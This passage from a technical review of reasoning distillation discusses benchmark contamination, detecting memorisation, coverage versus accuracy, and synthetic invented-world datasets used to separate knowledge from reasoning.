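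Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model, which also limits the risk. DeepSeek-R1's published students are Qwen and Llama models, so subliminal learning probably contributed little to their scores. The risk is more realistic when a Qwen3 model teaches another version of the same model, as in several experiments described earlier.

### Test questions inside trajectories

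A teacher can leak an answer much more simply by writing it down. Suppose the calcium carbonate question is in a test, and a training question asks how much carbon dioxide a lime kiln releases from 50 kg of limestone. The teacher might write: "10 g of CaCO₃ gives 4.4 g of CO₂, so 50 kg gives 22 kg." The training question passes a filter for test questions, but the trajectory contains the test answer. In mathematics, a trajectory that solves a different problem could state the one lemma that makes a test problem easy.

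Filtering the trajectories as well as the questions would help only when the wording matches the benchmark's. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", which are texts that pose the same task as a test question, pose a more general version of it or supply the insight needed to solve it. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of a set of CodeForces competition programming problems. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They did not measure how often a teacher had introduced a duplicate while answering an unrelated question.

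Such duplicates can raise scores considerably. Spiesberger and colleagues rewrote half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write trajectories for them. Training on these trajectories raised Olmo 3's accuracy on the other half of the test from 66% to between 86% and 88%. In a more realistic experiment, the rewritten questions made up 5% of 10,000 training examples, and three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than when trained without them.

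The student had seen no version of those other questions, so it must have learned something general. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because accuracy on a related test, TrueDetective, did not improve. But Olmo 3 scores only slightly above chance on TrueDetective, so a real improvement might not have shown up there. Among the other benchmarks, rewritten logic puzzles did not help at all, while rewritten MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

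### Questions the student had already memorised

The student model may have memorized benchmark questions before any teacher is involved. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asking them to continue it.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
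| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures are the percentages of questions that the model completed word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3.

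Training can draw out a memorised answer without teaching the model anything. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, its MATH-500 score still rose. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave reliable gains.

Many distillation studies, including DeepSeek's, use Qwen2.5 students and test them on MATH-500 or AIME 2024. Some of the improvement may therefore be better recall of old questions. Recall can't explain all of it, because in Lippmann and Yang's experiment the Llama and Ministral students gained far more on MATH-500 than the Qwen2.5 student did. Comparing two datasets on the same student is also safer than relying on its total gain, since the student starts with the same memorised questions in both cases.

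### Detecting contamination in a distilled student

Most detectors look for unusually high confidence, because a model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on. Researchers measure a detector with the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training question above a randomly chosen question the model has not seen. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

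Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, look at the student's output, since an outside auditor seldom has the teacher's trajectories. The student answers a question, and the detector records the probability p_i of each of its first 300 tokens. With the settings they recommend, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{300}(1-p_i)^{0.6}$$

where E is the number of tokens with a probability below 1. A low score suggests that the student trained on the question. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.06. If half of them have a probability of only 0.5, it is 0.36.

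With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student trained on the s1 dataset, this method had an AUC of 0.918. Its AUC fell to 0.728 when the student was trained on LIMO and 0.649 on s1.1, a later version of s1. Most older methods were close to 0.5. Even with a perfect score, the method would detect only whether a question was in the student's own training data, not whether the teacher had trained on the test.

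Contamination is harder to detect when the student already reasons at length. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained existing distilled models on test questions with written reasoning. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but nearly all of the ten detectors they tried performed close to chance. The contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so there was little difference to detect. When the students were ordinary chat models, some detectors worked well at first but became less accurate after the models went through reinforcement learning.

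In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's written reasoning entirely. If the model still answers a hard problem correctly, it may have memorised the answer. They report that this test detects contamination even when the training data contained only paraphrased test questions. Because the test examines a model's answers rather than its training text, it might also detect answers the model learned from a teacher. A correct answer to an easier question may not indicate memorisation, however, since an able model can solve such questions without written steps.

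### Practical checks

The most direct safeguard is a test written after training ended for the teacher, the student's base model and any earlier model that supplied data to the teacher. AIME 2025 is newer than Qwen2.5, but AIME 2024 is not. A lower score on the newer test doesn't prove memorisation, because its questions may be harder and both tests are very small.

Researchers can also change the numbers or names in old questions (a later section covers names), or generate new questions with a program. If a student has memorised "4.4 g", it should fail when the question starts with 15 g of calcium carbonate instead of 10. Rewriting won't expose the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues describe, since their students also improved on questions they had not seen. To detect it, they recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores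 well above chance.

Keeping a test private hides the answers from developers, but it prevents outsiders from finding and correcting mistakes in the test. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) also warns that even benchmarks with restricted access can enter training indirectly, including through distillation.

None of these checks replaces knowing which teacher wrote the data. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov and colleagues recommend teachers whose training data is public, so that others can search it for test questions. Most strong teachers don't meet that standard, but a developer who uses one can still publish its name and exact version. Readers can then rule out leaks through the teacher for any test newer than it, and check whether teacher and student share a base model.

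## Whether measured gains come from knowledge or from reasoning

One way to separate better knowledge from better reasoning is to give the student hundreds of attempts at each question on a test that the teacher has never seen. A student that has the necessary facts but reasons unreliably should succeed occasionally, while one that lacks a crucial fact should keep failing. Repeated failure is ambiguous, though, because the student could also lack a method for solving the problem.

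### Accuracy and coverage

Accuracy counts single attempts, while coverage, or pass@k, is the share of questions that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves question i with probability p_i on each attempt, its expected coverage over N questions is

$$\text{Coverage}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

This equals accuracy when k = 1, but when k is large, a question can get nearly full credit even if the model rarely solves it.

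Training can raise accuracy and lower coverage at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three questions. The table presents this example as one model before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving question 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of solving question 2 | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of solving question 3 | 50% | 0.3% |
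| Accuracy | 50.0% | 60.1% |
| Coverage with 2 attempts | 75.0% | 66.2% |
| Coverage with 256 attempts | 100% | 84.6% |

The trained model answers two of the three questions correctly more often, but it now almost never answers the third correctly. Its accuracy is higher on a single attempt, but the other model scores higher when each gets two attempts.

Researchers have to estimate coverage from a limited number of attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c are correct, the standard estimate for k attempts is

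$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Estimated coverage at k is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from n attempts include a correct one. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, estimated coverage at k = 5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A model that fails every attempt at a question may still be able to answer it. Kim and colleagues calculate that a model with no correct answers in 256 attempts has, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 1.2%.

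Lucky guesses also inflate coverage. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of finding the right one within 256 attempts. On a multiple-choice question, it would almost certainly succeed, so coverage at such a large k is uninformative for multiple-choice tests.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Coverage became central to this debate through Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. These are the results for one Qwen2.5-7B run on 821 mathematics questions held back from training:

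| Training steps | Accuracy | Coverage with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues checked how much of the base models' coverage came from guessing by reading the written steps for questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 such questions had at least one correct attempt with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the figure was 5 out of 6, excluding questions that looked easy to guess and one unclear case. Guessing therefore did not explain most of the coverage they checked, but the samples were small.

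Kim and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning might make a model worse at hard questions. DeepSeek-R1's algorithm compares attempts at the same question, so if they all fail, none of them affects training. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. Nearly all the updates then come from easier questions, and they can make the model even less likely to solve the hard one.

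Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled student with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the student had clearly higher coverage at every number of attempts they tried. They conclude that the student learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher. But they tested only one distilled model, and DeepSeek-R1's text supplied facts as well as reasoning patterns, so the gain could have come from either.

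### A student meant to learn reasoning but no facts

Kim and colleagues set out to separate the two ingredients. Their base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and they trained a "reasoning-only" student from it in four steps:

1. The base model made 256 attempts at each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH.
2. The researchers dropped every question that it never solved.
3. QwQ-32B wrote eight solutions to each remaining question.
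4. The base model trained on up to four correct solutions per question, with ordinary SFT.

They argue that the solutions should not have taught the base model new knowledge, since it could already solve these questions. For comparison, they used DeepSeek's distilled student built on the same base model, which probably learned both facts and patterns from its 800,000 samples.

The reasoning-only student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, though elsewhere the paper gives the base model's score as 62.6%, which would make the gain smaller. The student also had higher coverage than the base model with few attempts, but this lead disappeared as the number of attempts grew, and the base model sometimes overtook it. A student trained from Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern.

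DeepSeek's student kept its lead over the base model on AIME 2025, reaching a coverage of 70.0% with 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model. The base model was still at 56.7% after 512 attempts. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the lead because the test took place after DeepSeek-R1's release. A weak teacher doesn't explain the other student's failure to improve, because its teacher, QwQ-32B, reached 76.7% with only 64 attempts.

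Kim and colleagues also looked at the 18 MATH-500 questions that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. The reasoning-only student never solved 7 of them, compared with 2 for DeepSeek's student and 3 for a version of the base model trained by reinforcement learning. Some losses would occur without any training, because a question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of producing no correct answers in another 256 attempts. If the 18 questions were spread evenly between one and four successes, chance alone would produce two or three losses, and only the reasoning-only student had clearly more than that.

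They conclude that distillation raises coverage only when it adds new knowledge, and that reasoning patterns alone raise accuracy, though part of that gain comes with worse results on the hardest questions. On this view, Yue and colleagues were right that distillation extends what a student can solve but wrong about why.

### Other differences between the two students

The AIME 2025 gap of 13.3 points is four questions out of 30. Suppose DeepSeek's student solved the same 17 questions as the base model and four more. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. DeepSeek's student also did better on the hardest MATH-500 questions, and its 7-billion-parameter version had higher coverage than its own base model, so the rise is probably real. Its cause is much less certain, because the two students differ in several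 ways.

| | Reasoning-only student | DeepSeek's student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Training questions | MATH questions that the base model had solved at least once | Mathematics, code, science, logic and general tasks |
| Training samples | At most 30,000 | About 800,000 |
| Sampling temperature in the tests | 0.9 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek's student had at least 27 times as many samples, many of them for harder questions. Trajectories for hard questions contain longer searches and more changes of plan, so this student had more reasoning patterns to learn from as well as more facts. The earlier results on small students and long solutions suggest that the amount of data may matter especially for a model this small.

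A higher temperature makes a model's attempts more varied, which can help coverage, but it also causes more slips in a long solution. It is hard to tell which student the difference favoured.

The filter meant to keep out new knowledge was also very weak. The base model solved 97.2% of the training questions at least once in 256 attempts, so the filter removed only about 210 of the 7,500. A single success in that many attempts is weak evidence that a model has the knowledge a question requires. For example, a model that consistently gives the molar mass of carbon dioxide as 46 g/mol might still answer the calcium carbonate question with 4.4 g once, if a later mistake happened to cancel the error. The question would pass the filter, and training on the teacher's solution would then teach the model the correct molar mass.

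Kim and colleagues did not measure either student's knowledge. They inferred from the size and source of the training data that DeepSeek's student had gained some. To support this claim directly, they would need to show that the four extra AIME questions depend on a theorem or formula that the base model lacked and the student had learned. They describe their method as a practical way to isolate the effect of knowledge and acknowledge that the field needs more rigorous ones.

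The experiment shows that a student can become more accurate without solving a wider range of questions, but it leaves open whether anything besides new facts can widen that range.

### Accuracy gains with few new facts

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues gives better evidence that accuracy can rise without imported knowledge. They trained the base model on correct solutions from a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. That version had learned from rewards and not from a teacher's text, so its solutions should contain very few facts that the base model lacked. As a control, they trained another copy of the base model on its own correct solutions. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

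| Base model | Before training | Trained on its own solutions | Trained on its reinforcement-learning version's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 62.6% | 63.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.9% | 58.7% | 64.5% |

The smaller model gained 11.6 points to reach 74.2%, compared with 68% when trained on QwQ-32B's solutions. The text with the least new knowledge gave the better result, although the training sets also differed in size. Some of the gain may come from better recall of memorised MATH-500 questions, a known problem with Qwen2.5 models.

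Yu and colleagues approached the same problem with a much stricter filter. They had two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, attempt each of about 17,000 questions eight times, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly at least seven times. That left 444 questions for the smaller model and 643 for the larger one. A question that a model solves half the time has only a 3.5% chance of passing this filter. A question that it solves 1% of the time has almost no chance of passing, but would pass the filter in the reasoning-only experiment 92% of the time.

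The teacher, Qwen3-4B, wrote many solutions to each easy question, so that the training sets were about as large as one built from 3,000 random questions. Students trained on the easy questions gained almost as much accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks as students trained on the random ones. The teacher was also smaller than both students, so it is less likely to have known many facts they lacked. But it had received far more training in solving problems, and the students presumably learned that skill from it.

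A model can still learn some facts from a few hundred easy questions. Matching the random set would take around 50 solutions for each of the 444 questions, and a formula that recurs in 50 different wordings is easy to learn. But those questions can cover only a small part of the mathematics in the benchmarks.

A related experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this. They kept the number of sampled trajectories roughly constant and varied the number of questions, from 500 with 128 attempts each to 16,000 with 4 each, keeping only correct trajectories. Average accuracy differed by at most 1.2 points between the two extremes for all four students. If the students had mainly been learning facts, 32 times as many questions should have helped.

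### Where the two papers agree

Yu and colleagues conclude that learning structured reasoning is a central benefit of distillation, while Kim and colleagues emphasise new knowledge. The two papers seem to conflict because they measure different things. Both found that accuracy rises when students train on questions they can already solve. However, Kim and colleagues' claim about knowledge concerns coverage, and Yu and colleagues report only accuracy for the students trained on easy questions.

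In the comparison of correct and incorrect trajectories, coverage with 16 attempts rose for all four students under the standard loss. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went from 56.3% to 68.1% after training on correct trajectories and to 67.2% after training on incorrect ones. But those trajectories came from random questions, so the results don't show how training on easy questions affects coverage.

Sixteen attempts are also too few to test the claim. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. Training that helps the student solve such questions more often will raise coverage at 16 attempts, even if the student solves no question that the base model couldn't solve with more attempts. The reasoning-only student also had higher coverage than its base model when both had few attempts.

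### Tracing a student's sentences

Instead of counting solved questions, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* examines the text that students write. A distilled student answers test questions, and its teacher and the original student then process the same text. For each sentence, every model gets a score equal to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the sentence's tokens. The method sorts the sentences into four types:

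- A shared sentence has nearly the same score from all three models, with no difference above 0.1.
- A teacher sentence has a clearly higher score from the teacher than from the original student. The threshold was between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the model and the test.
- A student sentence has a clearly higher score from the original student than from the teacher.
- A boosted sentence has similar scores from the teacher and the original student, but a different score, usually a higher one, from the distilled student.

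The analysis covered two students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 models and one trained on the small LIMO dataset, using AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the students' text on average. In the two DeepSeek students, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers, and boosted sentences were more common in incorrect ones. The students had therefore carried over some of the teacher's behaviour to new questions. The correlation doesn't show that teacher sentences caused the correct answers, since easier questions might also produce more of them.

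The method identifies which model a sentence resembles, not whether it contains a fact or a reasoning pattern. It could label both "The molar mass of carbon dioxide is 44 g/mol" and "Let me check that" as teacher sentences. In the researchers' examples, teacher sentences in mathematics were mostly operations and checks, but in science they often contained relevant knowledge. Teacher sentences therefore seem to include both knowledge and reasoning, in proportions that vary with the subject.

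Averaging over a sentence can also hide a fact the student learned from the teacher. Suppose the original student gives "44" a probability of 0.05 and every other token 0.90, while the teacher and the distilled student give every token 0.90. In a sentence of 10 tokens, the original student's score is 0.67, which is 0.23 below the teacher's, so the method classes the sentence as a teacher sentence. In a sentence of 30 tokens, the gap is only 0.08, so the method classes the sentence as shared, although the student learned the same fact in both cases.

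The researchers also used the method to choose training data. For each of 10,000 science questions, they picked whichever of nine solutions had the most teacher sentences. Compared with random choice, this raised the student's score on GPQA Diamond from 39.9% to 42.9%, and its score on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test, from 44.0% to 48.0%. Facts about science are unlikely to explain the gain in mathematics. The gains on three other mathematics tests were smaller, at 0.2 to 1.6 points.

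Higher coverage may also come partly from learning to keep working on a long solution, rather than from new facts or reasoning patterns. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can handle only about 4,000 tokens effectively. Once the student that DeepSeek built from it had written more than that, nearly all its sentences became teacher sentences. The other two students started from models with longer limits and showed no such change. Yue and colleagues attributed the higher coverage of this same DeepSeek student to new reasoning patterns, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the reasoning-only experiment belongs to the same series.

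### Flexible reasoning from 920 solutions

A dataset with few facts can produce very large gains. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write one solution to each of 920 AIME questions from 1983 to 2023, then trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on all 920 solutions, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. The table compares the result with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning on 57,000 questions.

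| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | 920 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 8.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, coverage with 8 attempts | 27.9% | 53.4% | 74.7% |
| HMMT February 2025, accuracy | 1.9% | 20.9% | 34.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, accuracy | 34.9% | 57.7% | 60.0% |

The 25-point rise on GPQA Diamond is hard to explain by imported facts, because the training solutions were all about mathematics and the test is about science. The reinforcement-learning model gained nearly as much without any teacher text to copy. Most of this gain must have come from using existing knowledge better or from answering in the required way.

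The base model's scores also depend heavily on the prompt. It scored 70.1% on MATH-500 with no special format, but 41.7% with the format that Hu and colleagues used for distillation. Its weights, and therefore its knowledge, were identical in both tests, so scores can change this much without the model learning new facts.

In mathematics, the 920 solutions could have taught the student some useful theorems, but coverage with eight attempts doesn't show whether they did. The student's responses on AIME 2025 were about 14 times as long as the base model's, so its eight attempts used as many tokens as about 110 by the base model. Hu and colleagues did not report whether the base model would match the student's coverage with that many attempts. If it remained far below even after several hundred, that would weaken the claim that only knowledge raises coverage, because 920 solutions can contain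 only a limited number of new facts.

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to "flexible reasoning", meaning that the model tries several approaches and notices possible mistakes. GPT-4o counted about eight examples of each behaviour in the distilled model's average response to an AIME 2025 question, far more than for the base model or the reinforcement-learning models. Longer responses have more room for both behaviours, so the counts partly reflect length.

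They also tested the behaviour more directly, by blocking the trained student from producing words such as "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "but". Accuracy fell from 52.9% to 38.0% on AIME 2025 and from 60.0% to 56.0% on GPQA Diamond. (The main results give the unrestricted student 50.0% on AIME 2025, not 52.9%.) GPT-4o counted about 40% fewer instances of the two behaviours, and the student sometimes produced the same expressions of doubt in Chinese.

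Unlike most of the other tests, this one left the student's weights unchanged. The student had the same facts available with and without the ban, so the lower accuracy must come from how it used them. But banning words as common as "but" and "me" might damage any long piece of writing. Banning equally common words unrelated to doubt or changes of plan would show how much of the drop in accuracy came from such damage.

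### An experiment that would settle the question

Whether reasoning patterns alone can raise coverage remains unresolved. Researchers could test this by training four students from the same base model, with the same teacher, the same number of tokens and questions of equal difficulty. The trajectories would differ only in whether they contain facts that the base model lacks and whether they demonstrate patterns that it seldom uses, such as checking and changing approach. Researchers would then measure each student's coverage with several hundred attempts on new questions, some of which need the added facts.

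| Trajectories contain | If only new facts raise coverage | If patterns can raise it too |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No change | No change |
| New facts only | Rises | Rises |
| New patterns only | No change | Rises |
| New facts and new patterns | Rises | Rises |

The student that learns only new patterns is the deciding test, because its coverage should match the base model's if Kim and colleagues are right. The students that receive new facts would show how much those facts add when everything else stays the same.

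Another check needs less compute because it involves no training. Researchers could take the questions that DeepSeek's student solves and its base model never does, list the theorems and formulas in the student's correct solutions, and add them to the base model's prompt without any hint about how to use them. If the base model then began to solve the questions, it likely failed before because it lacked that knowledge or recalled it poorly. If it still failed after hundreds of attempts, it would probably lack something else.

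Both designs require researchers to establish which facts a model has already learned, which is very hard to do with real mathematics. A base model has been trained on many textbooks and may recall a theorem under one name but not another. A teacher's solution can also rely on a small fact that nobody thought to list. Invented facts avoid both problems, because the base model cannot have learned them before the experiment and the researchers have a complete list.

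## Training and testing reasoning in invented worlds

A researcher could rewrite the calcium carbonate question so that it is about an invented mineral, velthite. One mole of velthite weighs 90 g, and heating it releases one mole of a gas called tesk, which weighs 36 g. What mass of tesk does 10 g of velthite release? The answer is 4 g (10 ÷ 90 × 36), and the steps are the same as before. But no model can have read about velthite, and the question supplies both masses, so if training raises a student's score on such questions, the reason is not that it has memorised more molar masses. The student still needs to know what a mole is, since a researcher can invent the facts in a question more easily than the methods for solving it.

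### Two versions of one world

A low score on invented questions is hard to interpret alone, because the reasoning may simply be too difficult. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, therefore built two matching sets of articles, one with real names and one with invented names:

1. They took a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database with entries such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver".
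2. A language model renamed the people, places, organisations and other named things, keeping related names related. Vancouver became Metronis, and George Vancouver, who gave the city its name, became Altheon Metronis. All dates moved by 39 years.
3. GPT-5-mini wrote an article from each set of renamed facts. Because the names meant nothing to it, it could not easily add facts from memory.
4. The model then put the real names and dates back, which produced a second article with the same sentences.
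5. Finally, it tried to guess the real subject of each renamed article, and the researchers removed the articles that it identified.

Each version has 6,290 articles, and the whole process cost $372 in model fees. Gu and colleagues then wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that combine facts from several articles, such as "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" Two researchers checked 798 facts against the articles and found no contradictions.

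The knowledge advantage gap is the difference between a model's scores on the two versions:

$$\text{KA} = P_R - P_S$$

P_R is performance with real names, and P_S is performance with synthetic names. The results below are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

| What the model can use | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, renamed | Gap | Gap, Gemini-2.0-Flash | Gap, gpt-oss-120b |
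|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 19.8 |
| One search of the articles | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 21.5 |
| Repeated searching and reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All the needed articles, plus irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −9.2 |

The score of 0.2 shows that memory is useless in the renamed world. When the models had all the articles they needed, they scored slightly higher with invented names, possibly because remembered facts interfered with their use of the text. Most of the gap between the real and renamed versions in the two search conditions therefore seems to come from finding the articles. A single search by GPT-5-mini found 56% of the needed articles in the real version and 45% in the renamed one. The search tool relies on a language model, so part of the gap comes from that model's memory rather than the memory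 of the model answering the question.

A second task, in which the model has to get from one article to another by following links, shows its use of memory more directly. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target in 50.8% of cases with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. With real names, 48% of its reasoning steps mentioned something that had not yet appeared on any page, such as the fact that Ghent is in Belgium. Letting it read the articles raised its success rate from 19.8% to 30.6% with invented names, but only from 50.8% to 52.3% with real ones.

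*SYNTHWORLDS* hides only facts attached to names. Oxygen is still called oxygen, and the laws of physics stay the same, so a student could use a memorised molar mass in either version. For mathematics, Gu and colleagues suggest changing the notation, but a model that has memorised a theorem would probably still recognise it with different letters. The gap is therefore weak evidence about imported formulas and theorems, which are the facts at issue in Kim and colleagues' argument about coverage.

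### What a growing gap means

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a student takes both versions of a test before and after distillation.

| | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| After | 60% | 38% | 22 points |
| Gain | 20 points | 8 points | 12 points |

The 8-point gain in the renamed world cannot come from facts about the real people and places, so the student must have improved in some other way, perhaps in reasoning, reading or giving answers in the required form. Attributing the other 12 points to knowledge assumes that the effects of knowledge and of these other improvements simply add up.

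They may multiply instead. Suppose a correct answer requires both having the facts and reasoning correctly from them. Let r be the chance of correct reasoning, f the chance of having the facts in the real version and g the chance of having them in the renamed version. Then

$$P_R = f r, \qquad P_S = g r$$

The scores before training fit r = 0.50, f = 0.80 and g = 0.60. If g stays the same, the renamed score of 38% means that r has risen to 0.63. That alone would raise the real score to 50.7% and widen the gap to 12.7 points, without the student learning any new facts. A real score of 60% also requires f to rise to about 0.95, but this could happen if the student only became more reliable at recalling facts it already knew.

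In this simple model, the ratio of the two scores is f/g, so better reasoning doesn't change it. The ratio grows from 1.33 to 1.58, which suggests that the student got more help from real names after training. But unusual names often break into more tokens, and a small student may confuse them or copy them wrongly. If training helped mainly with familiar names, the ratio would grow even if the student learned no new facts.

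### Training on fictional families

Invented worlds can also supply training data. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that data written by language models is expensive, may contain false statements that are hard to check, and can bring in knowledge from the model's pretraining, so they used rule-generated data instead. A program creates both the questions and the answers, and an ordinary computer can produce as much of this data as a developer wants at almost no cost.

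They trained models by reinforcement learning, with no teacher, on 10,000 questions from one of four generators:

- PhantomWiki invents small communities of 25 people, writes an article about each person and asks questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" A question can require up to nine steps.
- GSM-∞ produces school-style word problems with 2 to 20 arithmetic operations.
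- Family-Relationships describes a family tree and asks how two of its members are related.
- Knights-Knaves asks which speakers are lying, given what each of them says.

The prompt contained all the necessary facts, and the reward depended on the final answer. The main experiments used four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Kabra and colleagues tested them on five sets of real-world questions that also require combining facts from several supplied passages.

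Scores rose on all five benchmarks. After training on PhantomWiki, the F1 score of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose by 56% to 131%, depending on the benchmark. The models also improved on new fictional worlds and on questions with more steps than any in training. On real questions that come with intermediate answers, the models' reasoning included more of those answers as training went on, although the reward never depended on them.

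Some of the improvement came from learning the answer format. In a control experiment, Kabra and colleagues rewarded models just for putting their answers inside the required tags. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 2% to 43% on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. It barely changed Qwen3-0.6B's score, so that model's gains are better evidence of reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 59% to 64% in the control and to 67% when trained on GSM-∞, so format could account for more than half of that gain, although Kabra and colleagues conclude that it played no part for the Qwen3 models.

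Real questions still made better training data than fictional ones. Models trained on HotpotQA did best on HotpotQA, and the same was true of two other benchmarks. Fictional data also helped less consistently with two larger models, which had 4 and 7 billion parameters, although memory limits forced the researchers to train these with worse settings.

### Searching an invented world

In those experiments the student never had to find a fact. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same group, gave models only the question and a search tool. The models trained on about 55,000 questions about a fictional community of 1,000 people. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models on the same number of real-world questions, most of them answerable from a 2018 version of Wikipedia.

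All four models improved on real questions. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 40.1 to 60.9 on HotpotQA and from 12.6 to 27.4 on FRAMES, a harder set based on newer articles. Training on real questions gave better results on the three benchmarks that use the 2018 Wikipedia, where Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7, compared with 52.2 after fictional training. On the newer benchmarks, fictional training gave better results for the Qwen models but not for Llama-3.2-3B or Phi-4-mini.

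The follow-up also used both versions of SYNTHWORLDS, which makes it a real counterpart to the invented student above.

| Model and training | Real names | Invented names | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 17.7 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fictional questions | 34.6 | 34.2 | 0.4 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, real questions (one run) | 37.6 | 25.1 | 12.5 | 1.50 |
| Phi-4-mini, before | 17.3 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 1.68 |
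| Phi-4-mini, fictional questions | 26.7 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 1.46 |

Kabra and colleagues report that training on real questions widened Qwen2.5-3B's gap from 8 to 11 points, while training on fictional ones closed it. They think a model can answer real questions from memorised facts, whereas fictional questions force it to learn to search.

The gap widened without a large gain in stored facts. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.2% before training, 14.8% after real questions and 14.4% after fictional ones. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, did not change. The ratio also complicates the claim about shortcuts, because it fell even after training on real questions, from 1.79 to 1.50 in the run shown. Much of the wider gap may therefore reflect higher scores on both versions. With fictional training, Phi-4-mini's gap still grew, although its ratio fell. Qwen2.5-3B's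 gap clearly closed on both measures.

### Programs that generate many kinds of task

PhantomWiki has only a few kinds of question, and a person had to design them. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the generators. It wrote eight programs for each of about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring". Each program has code to create problems at a chosen difficulty, turn them into English and check answers. The same model reviewed the code, and He, Weir and colleagues dropped any program whose problems did not become harder as the difficulty setting rose, which left 418 programs.

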